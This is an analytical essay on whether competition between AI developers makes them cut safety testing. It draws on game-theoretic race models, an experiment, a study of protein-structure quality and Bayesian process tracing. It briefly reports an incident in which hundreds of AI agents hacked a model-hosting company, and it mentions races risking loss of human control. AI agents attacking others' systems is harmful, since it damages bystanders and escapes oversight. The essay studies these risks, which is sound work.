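# Does competition make AI developers cut safety? Testing the claim with process tracing and the history of technology races

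## The claim that competition makes AI developers cut safety

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many people inside and outside these companies believe that competition makes developers cut safety by testing less and waiting less than they would if no rival were close behind. This belief is a main argument for regulating the companies together or for letting them agree to slow down. Because it is a claim about how competition affects organisations, evidence from earlier technology races is relevant as well as evidence from AI.

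Two former employees of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made the claim in 2026. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety", because falling behind is too damaging. Zarkesh (2026), who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that safety policies there had given way "in the name of competitive pressures". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), partly agrees, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom for commercial reasons can make AI's risks more acute. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, instead expects market forces and competition to push companies into making their models safe, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

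Much of this disagreement depends on who would suffer the harm. A customer who would lose money from a faulty model has a reason to pay for a sound one, and competition rewards the company that sells it. But if a model attacks strangers' computers, the victims had no part in the sale, and customers have little reason to pay extra to protect them. Zuckerberg could therefore be right about safety that protects customers, and Benton about safety that protects everyone else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way market-like pressure might also encourage the second kind. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei has a stake in the answer, but the account is at least specific enough to check.

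### Three versions of the claim

People often treat three different claims as one. The first is that competition speeds up development. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI count that as a benefit. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), they wrote that competition "drives progress", gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

Another version of the claim is that competition removes safety steps. A safety step is a specific test, review, safeguard or delay that is meant to lower the chance of harm and whose presence or absence someone can document. Benton and Zarkesh are mostly making this version of the claim.

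The most serious version of the claim is that competition makes disaster more likely. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that companies admit to catastrophic risks, say they are locked in a race, and make the risks worse by racing (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the United States and China risk a race to the bottom on safety, and perhaps the loss of human control, if they compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. The technologist Ramez Naam rejects this version in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), arguing that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that spreading AI widely protects against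 it.

Hurrying does not imply cutting safety steps, and cutting them does not imply greater risk. A company can hurry and keep every test by hiring more testers. It can also drop a test that would have found nothing. Risk can rise even with every safety step still in place if capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to control them, which is Amodei's argument for slowing down.

Blurring the versions of the claim makes estimates of the danger hard to interpret. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They defined "competitive dynamics" as developers or states seeking advantage through rapid development and deployment, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts rated it joint most severe, at 3.49 on a five-point scale. On average,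 they gave it a 16.6% chance (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion) within five years under business as usual. Because the definition combines speed, careless release and danger, an expert who feared speed alone could have given the same answer as one who feared skipped tests. The estimate therefore measures how worried the panel was, but not which version of the claim the experts believed.

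### When competition is a race

A race is a contest in which at least one party believes that arriving before a rival matters greatly. Companies compete all the time without believing this, and a firm that comes second with a cheaper product may do very well.

The essayist Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that electricity, cars and computers were not races between countries in any important sense. Some inventors and manufacturers got rich, but every developed country now has all three, and the balance of power hardly changed. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not, whereas a country two years behind in AI normally has slightly worse AI. On this argument, AI is a race only if, at some threshold, a system begins to improve itself so quickly that whoever gets there first leaves everyone else behind.

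The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) take the argument further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that the Moon race had a finish line, while military AI is a continuing build-up of capabilities with no end point, so the only lasting way to win would be to disable the rival for good. A leader also doesn't stay far ahead, because knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, without disclosing its methods. The release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

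One reply is that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson answer that those leads depend on factories, capital and craft knowledge, whereas AI advances spread through papers and researchers who change jobs. Another reply is that an AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns usually diminish, and that hardware and electricity will limit growth. This second answer looks weaker than it did in May 2026, when they gave it. By September, Amodei was reporting that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. That does not create a finish line, but it gives the leading developers a better reason to think that being first will benefit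 them.

Developers may be racing even without a finish line, because a race depends on what the participants believe. The evidence about those beliefs is fairly good. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose to describe a rivalry in which Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk each think the others cannot be trusted with extremely powerful AI. Arbel and Tokson themselves acknowledge that talk of a race may start one, since each country's investment alarms the other. Scholars of arms races look for this pattern in military budgets. Developers could therefore hurry just as much even if there is no prize for finishing first.

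### The five links

For a rival to end up raising the risk of harm by way of lost safety steps, five things have to happen in order.

1. A rival exists, or the people deciding believe that one does. American politicians describe a race with China, for instance, although Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.
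2. The deciders think delay is costly. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, ordered AI into military systems on the ground that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".
3. Schedule or resources change. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it, Arbel and Tokson note.
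4. Someone drops or shrinks a safety step. Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), and Zarkesh puts the removal of its commitment to pause alone down to competitive pressure.
5. Risk rises. Benton connects underinvestment in safety with an incident in 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

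These examples come from different organisations and do not form a single chain. Arbel and Tokson do not report that Meta's war rooms led anyone to skip a test, and Benton does not name the missing safeguard that would have stopped the agents. Supporting the claim in a particular case requires all five links in the same decision, which is a demanding standard. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a story that sounds likely at every step can still be more likely false than true. Theorists use formal models to work out when a developer would rationally give up safety for speed, but only records of real decisions can show whether one did.

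### Five explanations for the same decision

A chain of causes may mislead even when it looks complete. If a company plans eight weeks of safety testing for a new model but releases it after three, and a rival launched a similar model in the second week, an outsider would probably conclude that the rival's launch made the company cut five weeks of testing. But other sequences of events could have produced the same outcome.

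| Main explanation | What happened inside the company |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | The chief executive read about the rival's launch and brought the release forward the next morning, for fear of losing customers. |
| Another deadline | Managers had promised investors the model before a sale of shares, and had fixed the date months before the rival's launch. |
| The organisation's own habits | The company plans eight weeks every time and stops after three or four every time. It did so when it had no close rival. |
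| A hazard nobody understood | The testers ran every test they knew in three weeks, found nothing and saw no point in going on. The model had a fault of a kind nobody had thought to look for. |
| A choice later blamed on rivals | Managers considered the tests a waste of money and had long wanted to shorten them. When a journalist asked why, they mentioned the rival. |

At least two of the explanations other than rivalry could plausibly apply to AI. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, as they prepared to sell shares to the public, faced pressure to keep producing better models to justify their valuations. Arbel and Tokson suspect that the race may serve as "a convenient alibi" for companies that would have neglected safety anyway.

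The explanations can also overlap. The investors' deadline may itself stem from rivalry, since Mills adds that the companies must outpace competitors to earn a profit on their enormous spending. If the company sold shares to keep up with its rival, then rivalry indirectly set the deadline. A reasonable way to sort such cases is to ask whether the deadline would have been the same without the rival. The answer will often be a matter of degree, which is why each explanation includes the word "mainly".

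The word "makes", or the stronger "forces" that people sometimes use, raises a related problem. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, grants that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit and "the race they believe themselves to be in", but insists that they still have a choice. Both can be true, because competition may raise the chance that a company cuts a safety step without compelling it to. If two companies face the same rival and only one cuts its testing, rivalry is at most part of the explanation, and that company's habits are probably another part.

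### Seven mechanisms

"Competition" is still too broad a term for a cause, because rivalry can affect a project in several ways. A *threat trigger* is fear of a rival that starts a crash programme. *Momentum* keeps a programme moving fast after the rival that justified it is gone. *Overestimation* is haste caused by a mistaken belief about a rival's progress. *Schedule compression* happens when rivalry sets a date that leaves too little time for testing or review. In *catch-up risk-taking*, the party that is behind accepts more danger than the leader. A *conditional commitment* is a safety promise that weakens or lapses if rivals do not match it. *Outside restraint* works in the other direction, when regulation, liability, customers or professional rules keep safety steps in place during a race.

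The remedy depends on which of these is operating. Better information about the rival would reduce overestimation but do little about momentum. An agreement among rivals could keep a conditional commitment in place, but it would not help a company whose testing always runs short.

### Choosing the cases

A list of historical disasters cannot show that races cause disasters, because it leaves out the races that ended well. Suppose that ten of 100 large technology projects ended in disaster, and that nine of those ten were races. If 90 of the 100 projects were races, then 9 of 90 races and 1 of 10 other projects ended in disaster. Both rates are 10%, so racing made no difference. If only 50 were races, the rates are 18% for races and 2% for other projects, and racing looks very dangerous. The list of ten disasters is the same in both cases.

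Testimony about AI companies has the same weakness. Benton and Zarkesh worked at Anthropic, but people who resign and publish their worries are not a representative sample of the staff. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Zarkesh criticizes Anthropic in the letter but considers this delay a meaningful sacrifice that the company made on its own.

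The historical cases therefore include both successes and failures, and the same five links and five explanations apply to all of them. The cases are too few, and too far from a random sample, to estimate how often races end in disaster. But they can show whether a given mechanism operated and whether it is possible to maintain safety during a race.

The atomic bomb comes first because Germany, the feared rival, surrendered before the bomb was ready, so we can separate the threat trigger from momentum. The hydrogen bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s are included to test for overestimation, because historians can now compare what Americans believed about Soviet progress with what the Soviets had. The Moon race had a public deadline and people died on both sides, so it is a natural place to look for schedule compression. In the cases of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and driverless cars,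 the rivals are companies, as they mostly are in AI, and some were trying to catch up. Safety held in the races involving vaccines, Cold War submarines and the cloning of the insulin gene, and these cases are the most likely to show an effect of outside restraint. The AI cases run from 2022 to December 2026 and cover testing time before releases and safety promises that depend on what rivals do. They bear most directly on the claim, but their records are the thinnest because the companies keep most of the relevant documents private.

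## What models, experiments and statistics predict

Almost any large project has both a rival and a skipped test in its records, so finding the two together proves little. Testing the claim that competition makes developers cut safety requires more specific predictions, such as which party skips the test, or when. Several theorists have modelled races for a dangerous technology, and their predictions agree on some of these points and differ on others. An experiment with paid volunteers and a study of some 20,000 protein structures add evidence on how people actually behave.

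### A two-team race, worked through

The oldest and simplest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

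Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start with complete safety, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning rather than losing to the rival is worth s × e, which is 1 here, so the team gains about 0.01. It also loses 0.005, because the chance of disaster rises by 0.01 in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain is larger than the loss, so the other team lowers its safety too, and both keep cutting. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less, and at s = 0.5 the gain and the loss are equal. Neither team can then do better by changing its own safety alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Half of such races end in disaster, and each team has the same even chance of winning as when both were completely safe.

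When no team knows any team's capability, safety is s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team race restores complete safety. Doubling µ does the same, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

Information has a less obvious effect. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

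| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, information about capabilities raises the danger on average, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But it lowers the danger when the leader is well ahead. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead therefore chooses a safety of 0.8, compared with 0.5 without this information. The model leaves out mistaken beliefs, but its formula suggests that if the same leader believed it was only 0.2 ahead, it would choose a safety of 0.2.

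Adding teams does not always raise the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal (µ = 4, with enmity 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams cut safety in this version, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### When unsafe development wins

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds, each of which brings a small profit, with a large prize for finishing first. A safe developer pays for precautions and advances one step a round. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances k steps, where k is greater than 1, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Some simulated developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then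 copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, so profitable strategies spread without anyone calculating an equilibrium.

Suppose that the finish is near and the prize is much larger than the profit from any single round. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it and reach it k times as fast, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Safety gives the pair a higher expected payoff per round if 1 > k(1 − p), or equivalently if p > 1 − 1/k.

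An unsafe developer does better still against a safe one, because it takes the whole prize. Against one opponent of each type, an unsafe developer collects a total of three half-shares, multiplied by k(1 − p), while a safe developer collects one half-share. Safety therefore spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3k).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both developers earn more by being reckless. Above 78%, they are careful of their own accord. Between the thresholds, almost all developers end up unsafe, although they would all earn more if everyone were safe. Rivalry does the damage people fear only in this range. With more than two teams, the range grows until there is no level of risk at which developers choose safety of their own accord. Copying the rival's last move does not help, because even one unsafe rival is already on its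 way to winning the race by the time the others respond.

When the prize is distant, steady profits matter more, and safe strategies win even at a 60% risk of setback, a level at which unsafe ones won when the prize was closer. Behaviour then depends heavily on the chance that someone catches an unsafe developer and its product goes unused for that round. This resembles the outside restraint described in the previous section. Han and colleagues conclude that recklessness is sometimes best for everyone, but they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, so this conclusion does not extend to bystanders.

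### Leaders and laggards

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a narrower lead always means less safety if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) conclude that a close race can be either more or less dangerous. They model two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. Losing the contest reduces a state's utility by e, again called enmity, and a disaster reduces it by 1, which is always more than e.

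A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance, does not deploy early, and the danger rises if it catches up. A very hostile laggard whose inferior version might still work does deploy early, and may push the leader into taking more risk too. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and two level runners have too much to lose by cheating, but a runner who is a little behind may see a short cut as the only chance of winning. Since only some laggards can be expected to take risks to catch up, a case in which the weaker party stayed careful does not refute the prediction.

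The model also implies that safety research can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example with low enmity (0.3), both states deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20% only the leader does, and above that neither does. An engineering improvement that brought the risk from just above 17% to just below it would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the laggard would also deploy its most powerful version. A historian who looked only for missing tests would overlook this, because every safety step might still be in place.

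### More firms, and warnings that spur a rival

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

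Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI has become, on average, bad for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer as well as quicker to arrive when there are few firms, but makes it more dangerous when there are many.

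In the same model, if one firm convinces the others that it will move cautiously, they slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This result contradicts a common argument against slowing down alone. It holds only if the others believe the firm, so a promise with an easy way out should have much less effect.

Warning the public about a danger can lead rivals to speed up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to disclose it. A warning lets outsiders protect themselves, for example by patching software. But advanced laboratories discover such capabilities more often, so the warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. If the rival thinks this is likely enough, it will speed up. Laboratories that really are ahead have the most to lose when a rival speeds up, and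 they keep quiet more often.

A worked example shows how subsidizing reports might increase accelerations faster than warnings. Suppose that 60% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are ahead, and that a rival breaks even on speeding up when it believes there is a 50% chance that the laboratory is ahead. If the rival speeds up, a laboratory that is ahead loses 2 units and one that is not loses 1. The cost of reporting varies evenly from 0 to 10 units, and the benefit is 1 unit. Ding's formulas then imply that laboratories publish 6% of their dangerous findings and that the rival speeds up after a quarter of the warnings. If a subsidy doubles the benefit, laboratories publish 12% and the rival speeds up after half the warnings, so warnings double but accelerations quadruple. In both cases, half the warnings come from laboratories that are ahead, so someone who studied only the published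 warnings would notice no change in who was sending them.

Ding finds that if a laboratory warns only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings lower the total risk, even though they can make its rival speed up. This result can fail when there are subsidies. A confidential channel alongside the public one can make the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning.

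A real example is hard to find. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded a programme, running since February, that gave trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule, which only OpenAI's internal documents could show.

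### What the models take for granted

All five models assume the last of the five links, that going faster raises the danger. They can therefore show when a rational developer would accept more danger, but not that haste was dangerous in any real project. The assumption will not fit some projects. For instance, a failed launch may delay a company by longer than the tests would have taken.

The models also leave out two of the mechanisms that history might reveal: overestimation of a rival and momentum. Developers in the models may be uncertain about a rival, but they always judge the odds correctly. A lone team in Armstrong and colleagues' race would be sure to win and would choose complete safety. If a real programme kept taking the same risks after its rival had gone, the cause would have to be something outside the models, such as careers, sunk costs or a new purpose for the project.

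### An experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave like the developers in these models. They used a game based on the evolutionary model, which Han had helped to write. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round the player chose Safe, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

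People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held. The 60% and 90% groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation.

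The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Part of this may be because some pairs were more reckless throughout. In a statistical model that allows for such pairs, the figure falls to about 1.3, just short of conventional significance (p = 0.057).

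The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the analysis that best supports this, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% after a round in which both players had chosen Safe (p = 0.048). If the analysis omits the player's first move of the game, the figure falls to 27% and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. Choosing Unsafe also moves a player forward, so the effect of a player's position is hard to separate from the effect of their habits.

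Because everyone in the experiment had a rival, it can show how people respond to what happens during a race, but not how much more often competition leads them to choose Unsafe. The setback also hurt only the person who took the risk, unlike most of the AI harms that worry people. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that careless behaviour spreads between rivals, and rather less to the idea that people who are behind take risks to catch up.

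### Haste in structural biology

Better evidence comes from scientists competing over real work. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. The archive records when a team collected its experimental data and when it deposited the structure, and software scores each structure for accuracy and detail. Such objective measures of both haste and quality are unusual. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used them to study 20,434 structures of proteins that nobody had solved before.

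Scientists in this field often do not know whether anyone else is working on the same protein, and Hill and Stein could not observe how worried they were about it. So they predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using facts available beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Important proteins should attract more competitors, which should make teams hurry more. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th. Two teams finished at nearly the same time for about 6% of the less important proteins, and for 3.8 percentage points more of the important ones. Teams completed the important structures about two and a half months, or 11%, sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

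Important proteins may be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein controlled for the size and weight of each structure, which are good predictors of quality. The estimated effect shrank by only a tenth. They also compared structures from the same lead scientist, in case careless scientists prefer important proteins. The gap in quality was then about half a standard deviation, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

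The most persuasive comparison uses publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose task was to fill gaps in the archive. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to worry about coming second. If difficulty explained the results, it should have affected these groups just as much. But they spent slightly longer on the more important proteins, and the quality of their structures fell less steeply as importance rose. They were also much faster overall, taking 0.6 years on average against 1.7 for other scientists, partly because they often did not write a paper. Their average quality was still higher, although they worked on simpler proteins, so fast work is evidently not always careless.

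Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to be. Scientists from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a very competitive project. These are stated intentions, but because the variation was random, the difference is unlikely to have any cause other than perceived competition. Together with the archive data, this is good evidence for the first four of the five links, from believing there is a rival to skipping a check.

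There is much less evidence for the fifth link. Other teams later redid many of the poor structures, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Most of the lost quality eventually came back, so the main harm was wasted money. Nobody can undo a fatal accident, and people who expect to be held responsible for one may be less willing to drop a check.

### Predictions for the historical cases

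The predictions in the table are specific enough that a single project's records could contradict them. For example, if a company cancelled a test before anyone there had heard of the rival, the rival cannot be the reason. Two of the predictions also conflict. Armstrong and colleagues expect the leader to become less careful as its lead shrinks, whereas Stafford and colleagues expect some races to become safer when the laggard catches up.

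| Prediction | Basis | What it would leave in the record |
|---|---|---|
| More rivals mean less spending on safety | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Money or staff move from testing to development soon after a new rival appears |
| Hostility makes people accept more danger | Armstrong and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues | Memos accept a known hazard because of who would win otherwise |
| A shrinking lead makes the leader less careful | Armstrong and colleagues | The leader drops a safety step after learning that a rival is close |
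| A hostile and capable laggard takes more risk | Stafford and colleagues; weaker support from Fernández Domingos and Han | The party behind skips steps that the leader keeps, and restores them after catching up |
| Safety suffers most when the prize seems near | Han and colleagues | Reviews survive for years, then shrink once the deciders expect to finish soon |
| News of a rival's carelessness or progress causes haste | Fernández Domingos and Han; Ding | A dated report about the rival comes before the decision, and the deciders cite it |
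| People with little to gain from being first keep their checks | Hill and Stein | Groups outside the race run tests that competing groups skip on similar work |

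## Process tracing: weighing evidence inside one case

Process tracing means judging causal explanations of one case by evidence from inside it, such as memos, dates and the order of decisions. Political scientists use it to study single events, since nobody can rerun a project without its rival to see whether a cancelled safety test would have gone ahead. The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each piece of evidence. A chief executive's complaint about competitors and a dated order to cancel a test both fit the explanation that competition led the developer to cut safety, but they don't support it equally.

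### Van Evera's four tests

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence into four kinds of test, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out what each implies. The tests differ in whether failing rules out an explanation and whether passing is enough to accept it. The examples below test whether rivalry was the main reason the imaginary company released its model after three weeks of safety testing instead of the planned eight.

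| Test | Invented example | If rivalry passes | If rivalry fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The chief executive often mentioned the rival in interviews that year | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | The managers who cut the testing already knew about the rival's launch | Still a candidate, but little more | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | On the night of the launch, the chief executive emailed an order to stop testing because the rival was out | Strongly supported | Little changes, since executives also give orders by phone |
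| Doubly decisive | The board had ordered eight weeks of testing unless the rival launched first, and the log shows managers switching to three weeks under that order | Accepted, and the other explanations ruled out | Ruled out |

Passing the hoop test proves little here because everyone in the industry would have known about the launch. Several straws in the wind can together provide useful support, according to Collier, but doubly decisive tests are rare in social science.

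Which test a piece of evidence provides depends on what the researcher already believes. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer dies with a strange knife beside him. The knife is a smoking gun if nobody would carry one like it innocently, but a straw in the wind if it is merely unusual. Likewise, the email in the table would be much weaker evidence if this chief executive blamed the rival for every unpopular order.

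### From tests to odds

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four labels altogether, because evidence supports an explanation to a greater or lesser degree and does not come in types. Fairfield, a social scientist, and Charman, a physicist, use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For two explanations, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence E, it is:

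P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

The vertical bar means "given". The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true divided by its probability if H₂ is true. To estimate these probabilities, a researcher imagines that H₁ is true and considers how surprising the evidence would be, then does the same for H₂.

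Fairfield and Charman express the result as a weight of evidence in decibels:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀ (likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, 10 is 10 decibels, and 1,000 is 30 decibels. On this scale, researchers can add the weights instead of multiplying the ratios. The statistician I. J. Good thought that 1 decibel, a shift from even odds to about 5 to 4, was the smallest change in belief that people could reliably judge. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive at about 30 decibels, which in sound is the difference between a quiet bedroom and an ordinary conversation. They point out that an earlier illustration of a smoking gun, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, comes to only 6 decibels.

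The formula also shows why passing and failing a test can have unequal effects. Suppose managers would almost certainly have known about the rival's launch if rivalry was the reason (0.99), and would probably have known even if it was not (0.8). Finding that they knew adds 0.9 decibels in favour of rivalry. Finding that they did not know gives a ratio of 0.01 to 0.2, which is 13 decibels against rivalry. For the smoking gun, suppose the chance of finding the email is 0.3 if rivalry was the reason and 0.03 if it was not. Finding it adds 10 decibels, but failing to find it after a thorough search subtracts only 1.4.

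### Choosing what to compare

The figure of 0.03 is too vague because "not rivalry" could mean a date promised to investors, a habit of skipping tests or a manager who wanted an excuse, and the email would be more surprising under some of these explanations than others. Fairfield and Charman therefore insist on comparing an explanation with specific rivals. Their example is a murder suspect's glove found at the scene of the crime. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it.

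Fairfield's own research on a tax reform in Chile shows how large the difference can be. In 2005 the right-wing opposition voted to abolish a tax subsidy for wealthy shareholders. Fairfield argues that it did so because President Ricardo Lagos had publicly challenged it to during an election campaign in which inequality had become a major issue, and it feared losing votes if it refused. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before but gave up each time because the right resisted.

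Fairfield and Charman compare Fairfield's explanation with two others. The first is that Chile's political institutions encourage compromise. The interview evidence about the earlier failures is decisive against this, by 30 decibels, because the same institutions had existed all along. The second is that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005, since their holdings of eligible shares had shrunk. This fits the earlier failures nearly as well as Fairfield's explanation does, so the same interviews favour Fairfield's by only 3 decibels, which is almost no help in choosing between the two.

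### Who said it, and why

Much of the evidence about AI companies consists of what people say about their own decisions. Fairfield and Charman recommend defining such evidence as "source S stated X" instead of X. If a company tells reporters that competition left no time for a safety review, the researcher must explain why the company said this. The company may have said it because it was true, but companies also gain by blaming rivals, because this makes a choice look like a necessity and puts the responsibility for a solution on governments or the whole industry.

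Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company would blame competition with probability 0.6 if rivalry really was the main reason, and with probability 0.4 if the real reason was a date promised to investors. The statement then favours rivalry over the investor deadline by 1.5 to 1, or 1.8 decibels. But if managers simply thought the review was a waste of money and needed an excuse, the probability might be 0.9. The same statement would then favour that explanation over rivalry by 1.5 to 1. In either case, more statements of the same kind from the same company would add very little.

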